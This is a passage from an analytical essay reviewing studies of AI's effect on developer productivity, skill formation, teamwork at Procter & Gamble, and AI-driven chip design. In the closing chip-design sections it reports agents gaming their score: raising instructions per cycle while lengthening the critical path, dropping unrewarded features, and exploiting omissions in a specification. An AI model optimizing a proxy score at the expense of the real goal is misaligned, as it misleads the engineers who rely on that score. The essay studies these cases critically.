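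A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each, with or without AI. The other two involve converting hundreds of old test files to a new format, and each takes ten hours by hand or two with AI. All ten tasks would take 8 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 36 hours by hand and 8 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 20 hours with AI, a saving of 44%. But she dreads doing a conversion by hand, so she leaves both off the list she gives the researchers. They measure no saving, because the other eight tasks take the same time either way. If she leaves out only one conversion, they compare 26 hours with 18 and measure a saving of 31%. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks she submits. Developers who don't take part at all distort the result in the same way, because all their tasks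 are missing from the trial.

Lower pay made this worse. METR had cut its hourly rate from $150 to $50, so the eight extra hours of a conversion done by hand would have earned the developer $400 instead of $1,200. METR concludes from its interviews that the refusals came mainly from higher expectations of AI, but the two changes happened together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones made work without AI look faster than it was.

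The other difficulty was measuring how long tasks took. By late 2025, many developers were starting an agent on one task and working on something else while it ran. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. With AI, a developer spends 20 minutes instructing the agent and reviewing its code, and the agent runs for 90 minutes in between. AI appears to cut the time by two-thirds if she reports only her own 20 minutes, and to nearly double it if she reports all 110. Either answer is defensible, and unlike the missing tasks, this problem can bias the estimate in either direction.

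### Felt speed and measured speed since then

In July 2026 Kwa wrote that a randomized trial of AI's effect was no longer possible because developers preferred to work with AI. As one of several substitutes, METR (2026) analyzed records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that in January 2026 the agent cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, because people also give an agent tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples of such tasks at METR include building a web page for viewing long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

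Even people who judge their speed correctly can overestimate how much AI helps them, because the work they speed up may matter little. A researcher who builds a chart viewer in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but she has gained little if the project hardly needs the viewer. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the medians on three questions about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

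Much larger gaps have appeared since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR found the company's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, since progress also depends on computing power, but the contrast shows that a personal estimate is a poor guide to the output of a whole organization.

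Time spent on checking explains part of the difference. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by a team from MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that worked alongside developers increased the lines of code the developers wrote by 741%, but increased finished software releases by only 20%. Under the bottleneck formula, an 8.4-fold increase in code and a 1.2-fold increase in releases would mean that writing code had taken about 19% of the time needed to produce a release. The real share was probably higher, because many of the extra lines may be padding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies and found that the delay was in code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers commented more and sent back a larger share of changes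 for revision.

METR's most recent experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), avoids the problem of refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants all worked on making the same language-model training program run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR chose the task, so participants had no reason to hold tasks back. However, the pilot only measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

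### Preferring a tool, losing a skill and being unable to do the work

The refusals that spoiled METR's trial are some evidence about whether developers depend on AI. One developer told METR that "my head's going to explode" from doing too much by hand, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The median survey respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, though METR regards this figure as weak evidence. OpenAI's researchers would trade a large part of their teams' staff or computing power to keep their agents. These strong preferences don't show that people couldn't work without AI, since people would give up a great deal for a tool that only saves them time.

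People can also prefer working with AI enough to ignore a researcher's instructions. When Shen and Tamkin piloted an experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with paid online volunteers, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

The experiment they eventually ran, an Anthropic project, was about learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The participants had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

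The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), and it was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The researchers also watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

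| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
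| Asked for code, then questioned the assistant until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own way of working, so people who learn well may just ask better questions. Participants took the quiz minutes after the work, and Anthropic acknowledges that an immediate quiz may not predict long-term skill. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because agents require their users to write fewer questions.

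Two other studies also link AI use to weaker skill development. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-stage experiment with logic puzzles in which participants could ask for AI help only in the second stage. Those who asked for it did worse in the third. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had made the teams for two major international contests. The paper's explanation is that teams admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it to avoid practice. The results of both studies may also reflect weaker learners relying more on AI.

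All three studies are about people acquiring a skill, whereas METR's developers already had theirs, with a median of ten years' experience in the later trial. METR's figures cannot show whether experts lose ability, because each one compares work with AI to work by hand. The returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, a change that either better tools or fading skill could have produced. For a task that took 100 minutes with AI in both years, fading skill would produce the same change if the time by hand grew from 84 minutes to 122. A decline that steep in less than a year is hard to believe, but the figures could not distinguish a small decline from a small improvement in AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find that AI raises immediate performance and leaves later unaided ability flat or lower. But these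 experiments are small, and the companies that collect large-scale records of AI use do not see what people can do alone.

Developers can also be unable to do some work without AI even if they have lost no skills. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. While 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond them. If their AI disappeared, the second kind of work would stop.

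Studies in which people lose access to AI fit this description. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which Wiles and colleagues gave consultants without technical training an AI for data science. The consultants lost their new abilities when they lost access, and Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Shen and Tamkin also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that AI improved the performance reviews and other short texts people wrote, but not the next text they wrote alone. Losing these gains does not mean that people ended up worse than they began.

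A larger withdrawal took place in 2026, though not as an experiment. According to the blog post *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for all customers. A later post by the same writer, *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing an academic paper?*, says the government lifted the ban some weeks later. The posts do not measure the effect on anyone's work, and customers could still use other models.

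### Answers to the six questions

The developers chose the problems, since every task came from their own lists. By the later trial, AI had some influence on their choices. Several developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited agents.

Both trials measured hours, so they don't show who had the decisive idea. A developer who found the cause of a bug and let the AI type the fix would look the same in the data as one who typed a fix the AI had thought of. The screen recordings might distinguish the two, but the researchers labeled the recordings by activity, not by who had the idea.

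In early 2025, the developers could clearly finish their work without AI. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the core of a change to the same projects, but they usually left out documentation or tests that the maintainers required. AI's role was therefore extension, even though it slowed the developers down. By the end of 2025 it probably did make developers faster, but nobody knows by how much.

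The developers did the checking, along with the colleagues who reviewed their changes before adding them to the project. Shen and Tamkin's quiz partly supports Lotz and Wenzel's worry about checking, since the gap between the groups was widest on finding errors. A similar worry applies to the training of young mathematicians.

Credit and responsibility stayed with people in both trials, because a developer submitted each change and answered the reviewers' objections. This is becoming less clear-cut on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. METR notes that by February 2026 about 4% of all recorded changes there listed Claude Code as an author.

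If the developers of early 2025 had stopped using AI, they would have lost only the feeling of working faster. For today's developers, METR has an unusually good baseline in the 110 timed tasks that its first 16 participants did without AI. If the same people did comparable tasks without AI now, the results would show whether their unaided skill had held up. However, those who have come to rely on AI most are the most likely to decline to take part.

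## An AI in place of a teammate at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) compared working with an AI to working with a human colleague, which METR's trials could not do. The experiment randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without an AI.

### The workshops and the grading

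New products at the company usually start with very small teams that include someone from research and development (R&D) and someone from the commercial side. The experiment copied this arrangement in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Participants worked on real problems that senior managers had identified in their business units, such as baby care or grooming. One problem was how to persuade people who had never used a type of product to try it. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal explaining the reasons for it and the work required. Participants with AI received an hour of training and then used a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

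Twenty-two graders, all MBA or engineering students or recent graduates, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether an AI had helped. Each proposal received about three scores, which the researchers averaged. Graders often disagreed, and their scores for the same proposal correlated at only about 0.2. This makes differences between the groups harder to detect, but it doesn't favor any group. The blind grading is an important safeguard because four of the eleven authors work for Procter & Gamble, which has also given money to Harvard Business School.

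The table gives quality in standard deviations, which measure how much scores varied among people working alone without AI. A gain of 0.37 would lift an average proposal above about 64% of that group's proposals.

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality compared with working alone without AI | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
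| Chance of a proposal in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Time compared with working alone without AI | 0 | about the same | 16% less | 13% less |

The time savings appear to be based on plain averages. On a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the slowest participants, they are 31% and 27%. A typical person working alone spent about 25 minutes on the task without AI and 18 minutes with it. The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, omits the time results and counts 791 participants, 776 of whom completed all the surveys.

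AI also changed the kind of ideas people had. Among people working alone without it, R&D staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Proposals from pairs without AI fell into two clusters, one technical and one commercial, probably because one partner's view had prevailed, while proposals from pairs with AI formed a single group. The evidence for two clusters is thin, because the statistic used to detect them was 0.564, barely above the 0.556 of a flat distribution. The result for individuals is more striking, because the company pairs people to bring in the other department's view.

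### One person with AI against two people without

A person with AI scored 0.37 and a pair without AI scored 0.24. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.09 in the pair's favor to 0.35 in favor of the person with AI. A large advantage for the pair is therefore unlikely, though the trial doesn't prove that the two arrangements are equally good. The person with AI also used about a third of the pair's total working time, since both members of the pair spent about 26 minutes.

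The AI seems to have replaced mainly experience in product development. Among people who did not regularly do this work, pairs without AI scored only 0.02 higher than individuals without AI. Individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher, about the same gain as pairs without AI that included a regular product developer.

The researchers also estimate how much of AI's benefit came from replacing a partner. AI raised quality by 0.37 for people working alone but by only 0.15 for pairs. They reason that the 0.15 is help anybody could use, and that a partner would otherwise have provided the remaining 60% of the individual gain. They call this split indicative, and it is uncertain because the gain for pairs could easily be zero, given its margin of error. The same pattern would also appear if good proposals were harder to improve than poor ones, even if AI was not replacing a partner.

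A human partner may still help produce the best ideas. Pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to write a proposal in the top tenth, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) suggests a similar pattern among entrepreneurs.

### What the person still did

An AI can provide some of the benefits of a partner without doing what a partner does. At Procter & Gamble, managers chose the problem, and the participant decided what to ask the assistant, when to stop and which idea to develop. Participants who kept any of the AI's text sent it about 19 requests on average. Those whose proposals consisted entirely of AI text sent about 24, so even they had usually directed a long exchange.

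Some of the assistant's more colleague-like behavior came from prompts the researchers had written, which told it to ask the participant questions, play a customer, or hold back from offering a solution. However, only 38% of participants used these prompts, and the others did just as well.

It is harder to tell who had the decisive idea, because the researchers recorded every exchange but traced only where the sentences came from. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their sentences almost word for word from the AI. The five initial ideas were already better with AI, so it did more than improve the wording. The AI probably contributed enough that a person in its place would have received some credit.

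People still chose between the ideas, and those with AI chose less well. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time and people with AI about 37%, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people are worse at judging ideas they haven't fully worked out themselves. Participants may never have asked the AI to choose, so the trial doesn't show how well it would have done.

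In 2025 Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that AI is "no longer merely a passive tool". In the journal version, they wrote that AI "may be more than a passive tool", which fits the evidence better.

### Feelings about the work

Before and after the task, participants rated their positive feelings (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) and negative feelings (anxiety, frustration and distress). Compared with people working alone without AI, positive feelings rose by an extra 0.27 standard deviations in pairs without AI, 0.46 in people working alone with AI and 0.64 in pairs with AI. Negative feelings fell by about 0.23 standard deviations in both AI groups. The researchers take this as a sign that AI can supply part of the social and motivational benefit of a teammate.

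A simpler explanation is that people enjoy a good tool. Participants with AI finished sooner and wrote more than twice as much. Participants had also signed up for a program to learn about AI, so those who started without it may have been disappointed. The ratings are useful for predicting whether staff will keep using AI, since those who felt better also expected to use it more. Neither the ratings nor OpenAI researchers' preference for a model over a human engineer's help is evidence that an AI shared anyone's aim.

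People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. Procter & Gamble's staff seem to have underestimated what AI did for them, whereas METR's developers had overestimated it.

### Agents that act on their own

The assistant at Procter & Gamble only answered messages. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, built an online workspace in which an AI could act without waiting for a request. Every ten seconds, the software prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether to act. The agent could write messages, edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit finished work. In October 2024, 2,310 paid online recruits completed the trial, and the analysis covers 2,234 of them. Each had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with a partner, either another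 recruit or the agent. Nobody told them which, but 94.5% of those with the agent worked it out.

People working with the agent produced 50% more ads per person than people working in pairs, but a pair still produced more than one person with the agent. The totals imply about 7.7 ads from two people and 5.8 from a person with the agent. Raters preferred the text of the ads made with the agent and the pictures of the ads made by two people. The ads made with the agent also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where both kinds performed about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report.

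People treated the agent more like a subordinate than a peer. They sent it 56% more messages than people sent to human partners, with a larger share about the task, and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. Friendly conversation was correlated with higher output in human pairs but with worse ads when the partner was the agent. People chose how to talk to their partners, so the friendliness may not have caused these differences. Still, it is odd for a teammate to be most useful to people who don't treat it as one. Ju and Aral describe the agents as active collaborators but also say that coordination with them was "more directive than mutual". Bratman's travelers adjust to each other, whereas here most of the adjusting consisted of the agent following people's instructions.

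Both trials used models from 2024. Current models are far stronger, and current agents can also search, calculate and run code for hours. If the trials were repeated now, AI would probably replace more of a partner's work. It is less clear whether AI would be better at judging ideas, given METR's recent results on open-ended work.

Both trials were also over within a day. *Out of sync* (2026) observed teams that worked with an AI agent for five weeks. Teams with a "supportive" agent at first rated their collaboration lower than teams with a "cognitive" one, but by the end they rated it higher. Ratings from a single day, like those at Procter & Gamble, would have missed the reversal. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions with simulated people and found that adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing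 coordinated them. Sharing notes and requiring a designated member to approve certain actions improved the results.

### Whether the two together beat the better one

Neither trial had a graded group in which AI worked without a person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked GPT-4o to solve the same problems by itself, but they report only how similar its answers were. If those answers had also scored 0.37, the person would have added nothing to the quality. Without their score, nobody can say whether the production formula for extension or the one for automation fits the result.

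Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In an experiment of the same design with photographs of birds, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task can also tell when to trust it, while people who are worse overrule it at the wrong moments.

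Those experiments ended in 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also included AI alone, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, though this too is a correlation.

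These averages do not settle what happened at Procter & Gamble, because most of the older experiments asked people to choose between fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, the 2024 analysis found that combining a person with AI gave a gain of 0.19 over the better of the two alone, which could be due to chance. AI alone is also harder to outperform now. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) also finds that both kinds of team become less creative as they grow.

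An AI can still count as a teammate when the human–AI pair does worse than its better member, since human groups often do worse than their best member too. But if the AI is the stronger of the two, the person's involvement is lowering quality, and she has to be kept involved for other reasons, such as checking the work or answering for it. People may also improve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn. Results were somewhat better where people found out how well they had done.

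Short experiments also miss what colleagues do for each other between tasks. IO+'s *AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?* (2026) reports an example from Josette Gevers, who studies teams at Eindhoven University of Technology. Two programmers each ask an AI for help instead of asking each other. Both finish sooner but then discover that their solutions don't fit together. The Procter & Gamble trial could not have detected a loss like this, because each person or pair handed in a single proposal. It also could not show whether people came to depend on AI. People who started without AI later repeated the task with it, but the researchers never asked those who started with AI to work without it.

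## AI in chip design

Chip designers can judge much of their work by running programs that test whether a circuit still behaves correctly and estimate how fast it will run. An AI system can therefore try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that score well, without waiting for people to judge them. The Procter & Gamble trial, by contrast, needed 22 graders, who often disagreed.

### From specification to silicon

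A chip begins as a specification of what it must do and how fast. Engineers then describe its circuits in code, using a language such as Verilog. They call this code RTL (register-transfer level) because it specifies how data moves between registers, which are small data stores, at each tick of the chip's clock. A synthesis program turns the RTL into logic gates, and placement and routing software positions the components and wires them together. Meanwhile, verification engineers simulate the design and check its behavior against the specification. Finally, the company sends the layout to a factory, a step engineers call taping out.

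*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. Verification often accounts for more than half of the cost. One tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a company can't release a faulty circuit and fix it later, as it might with software.

Designers judge a chip design by its power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity the chip uses, how fast it works and how much silicon it takes up. Area affects the cost of making the chip. A processor's speed is the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. Each cycle must be long enough for a signal to travel through the slowest chain of gates, called the critical path. A change that raises instructions per cycle by 20% but makes the critical path take 25% longer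 leaves the processor at 1.2 / 1.25 = 96% of its old speed.

### AlphaChip and its disputed results

Google's AlphaChip handles one step in this sequence, choosing positions for macros, the large blocks on a chip such as memory arrays. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. AlphaChip starts from a blank grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward at the end based on the quality of the layout. Over many attempts, it learns which placements lead to high rewards. Google first trains it on blocks from earlier chips, then runs it on blocks for new chips.

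Finishing a layout properly takes too long to do after every attempt, so AlphaChip trains on a quick estimate. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested a version that minimizes

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion,

where density measures how tightly the components are packed and congestion how crowded the wiring is.

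Google researchers announced their chip layout method in *Nature* in 2021, writing that its layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Other Google researchers claimed in a 2022 study that simulated annealing, an older method, did better when properly programmed. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly the ones that improve it. Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023. The *Nature* team replied that these critics had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used too little computing power and tested designs for outdated manufacturing processes.

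Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work, publishing the update in 2025. They used the trained model that Google had released in 2024, gave it twice the recommended number of training rounds and added designs for a 7-nanometer process. These are their results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor:

| Layout by | Training cost (lower is better) | Wire (meters) | Power (milliwatts) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
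|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | none |

The human layout has the worst training cost and the best timing. AlphaChip's layout has a much better training cost but uses 28% more wire. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine combinations of design and process, while AlphaChip had better timing in six. Cadence's program, on sale since 2019, produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases.

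Cheng and colleagues also compared the score AlphaChip is trained to minimize with the final results for 30 of its layouts of one design. Their correlations imply that the layout with the lower score had less wire in about 70% of pairs. The score predicted timing little better than chance. AlphaChip may therefore be good at the task Google set it and still produce mediocre chips, because that task differs from what designers want.

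Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip has laid out parts of three generations of Google's AI processors, called TPUs, and that the chip company MediaTek has adapted the system. According to The Decoder, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than human experts achieved, and 25 blocks of the next generation, Trillium. The comparison is with Google's layout team, so it doesn't show whether a commercial program would have done as well.

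The dispute is unresolved. The trade publication DCD quotes Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and critic, as saying that nobody can reproduce the *Nature* results without Google's private data. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction. AlphaChip may well work for Google, which can train it on many of its own blocks. The public tests count against the broader claim that AlphaChip beats existing methods, although they leave out a newer option that combines it with another placement program.

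### AlphaEvolve and a circuit in Google's next chip

AlphaChip can move blocks around but can't change what is in them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, rewrites code, including the code that describes circuits. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, a program that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database, and a language model proposes changes to them. The evaluator runs and scores each result. Only the best correct versions enter the database, where they can be changed again in later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations.

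Suppose the first version describes a circuit that multiplies two numbers. The evaluator rejects any version that gets a test product wrong and scores the others by estimated area. The model might propose removing two wires that always carry a zero, without needing to know in advance that the change is safe. The products stay correct and the area falls, so the smaller circuit becomes a starting point for the next round.

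In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPU. Google's engineers presumably verified the circuit, but the announcement doesn't include who checked it or how large the gain was. If Dean's description is accurate, the circuit counts as a decisive idea. Google also regularly uses AlphaEvolve to improve the design of its TPUs.

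### OpenAI's work with AMD

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved AMD's flagship graphics-chip designs by up to 14% in power, performance and area, compared with versions that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimized. The models rewrote the RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic, then used Synopsys chip-design software to verify that each rewritten block behaved as before and to weigh trade-offs among the three measures. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and added others to its files for future chips. It also verified single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship processor.

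The 14% is the best result, and OpenAI does not explain how it combined three measures into one percentage or say how many proposals AMD's engineers rejected. OpenAI says the work achieved roughly a year of progress, at the usual rate of improvement, in less than five months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* adds that OpenAI did not disclose which models it used. Both companies benefit from a good result, since an earlier deal gave OpenAI an option to buy up to 10% of AMD, as eWeek's *OpenAI Inks Chip Deal With AMD* reported.

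AMD has said less. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, praising "@OpenAI + @AMD engineers", while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attributed the progress to "our models". In an earlier statement about joint research, AMD described using AI to automate the software that makes models run efficiently on its hardware. AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is stronger evidence than either remark, because a faulty circuit would cost the company far more than an inaccurate announcement.

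OpenAI has more detailed results for Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. Its team estimates that changes proposed by models cut the area of the logic gates by about 13% in one main unit and 10% in another, and it confirmed the changes in the manufactured chip. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

### Processors designed by agents

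The AMD work improved circuits that people had designed. Krishna and colleagues at Verkor gave their agent, Design Conductor, only a 219-word specification for a small processor, manuals, standard design software and a reference simulator. Within twelve hours, the agent had produced several complete layouts.

The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, then wrote the RTL and a test for each part. Next, it ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared every step with the reference simulator. When one comparison showed a wrong value in a register, the agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had fetched the next instruction before the jump took effect, and carried it out instead of discarding it. After fixing such errors, the agent used timing reports to speed up the design.

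The best version ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, below the specified 1.6 GHz, and was about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Verkor has reported only simulated results. The agent chose the multiplier's structure and the processor's method of handling branches without being told to, although both follow known designs. It also made beginner's mistakes, once reasoning that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a shorter critical path, as though the circuit ran line by line like software. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

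A second project, *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), started from a much better processor, an open-source design that researchers had developed for more than a decade. In each round, agents studied detailed records of how the processor handled test programs, proposed changes and wrote them into the RTL without human intervention. One agent noticed that requests to main memory were queuing even though the memory had spare capacity. It found that separate parts of the cache were giving their requests the same identification number, which forced the memory to handle them one at a time. The fix cut the time spent waiting for such requests by 7% to 32%, depending on the program.

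The final design ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast as the original. Most of the techniques came from published research, so the agents' contribution was to work out which ones this processor needed and make them work together. The final run took less than a month, but Cui and colleagues had spent many months designing and testing the system that ran the agents.

### People still write the score

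All of these systems depend on an automatic test of whether a change is correct and a score that measures whether it is better. A mathematician's proof checker tests correctness more completely than simulation does, because simulation covers only the programs someone chose to run. The score is harder to get right, and optimizing it may not preserve qualities it leaves out.

Cui and colleagues first scored designs by instructions per cycle. The agents raised this figure by 74%, but they also made the critical path 2.5 times as long, so the result would have run about 30% slower than the original. The researchers then changed the score to time per instruction, and the agents found the faster design. Because factories keep the details of modern manufacturing processes secret, the agents could still only test their circuits on an open 130-nanometer process. The final design's critical path was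 21% shorter than the original's on that process, but 14% longer when the researchers tried it on a commercial 16-nanometer process. That would reduce the speed-up from 2.34 to about 1.6.

OpenAI found a similar gap when it tested its models on two small open-source processors. The models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI gave a design zero if it failed a correctness check or used more than 16 times the original area, and otherwise scored it by estimated instructions per second on programs the models had not seen. OpenAI suggests that part of the advantage of starting from requirements may have come from leaving out features in the original that the score did not reward, such as counters that help engineers measure performance.

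The written specification can cause the same trouble. When Krishna and colleagues left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, their agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. When they included the limit, the agent built its own counter to check that it was meeting it.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement? (2026)* points out that a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery, and favors training a program on experts' work to estimate a layout's quality. Engineers would not have to write a scoring formula, but the standard would still come from them.

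In Licklider's terms, people still set the goal and the criterion of success, but hand over much of the direction and integration. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes such a split in another processor project. A person set the goals for each stage, suggested broad directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design, coding and verification. This is automation within a scored task, but without a person the project would stop at the next decision about what to build.

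### Faults found after manufacture

If a customer found that one of AMD's new graphics chips occasionally returned a wrong number, and engineers traced the error to a circuit that OpenAI's model rewrote, the customer would turn to AMD, which accepted the change and sold the chip. AMD's contracts would determine whether it could recover any of the cost from OpenAI, or from Synopsys if Synopsys's software had wrongly passed the circuit. Companies are already in this position with placement software, which arranges millions of gates that no engineer inspects one by one.

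Inside the company, responsibility depends on the kind of fault. If the circuit does not match the specification, verification missed the fault, and the people who approved the tape-out have to explain why. If the circuit meets a specification that omitted something customers needed, the people who wrote the specification made the mistake, even if a model exploited the omission.

Finding the cause of a fault may be harder than deciding who is responsible for it. Engineers can usually ask a colleague why she built a circuit a certain way, but a model's explanation is less reliable. A circuit that surprised Google's own experts may also take them longer to diagnose. Good records would help. Cui and colleagues' system stores each version's parent, code changes and agent logs, so an engineer could at least find the round in which a fault first appeared.

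Someone would still have to understand the circuit. Krishna and colleagues expect senior engineers to supply the judgment while AI agents do almost all the other engineering. Junior engineers would then have little of the work through which they now develop that judgment.

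## Hypotheses and experiments proposed by AI in biology and physics

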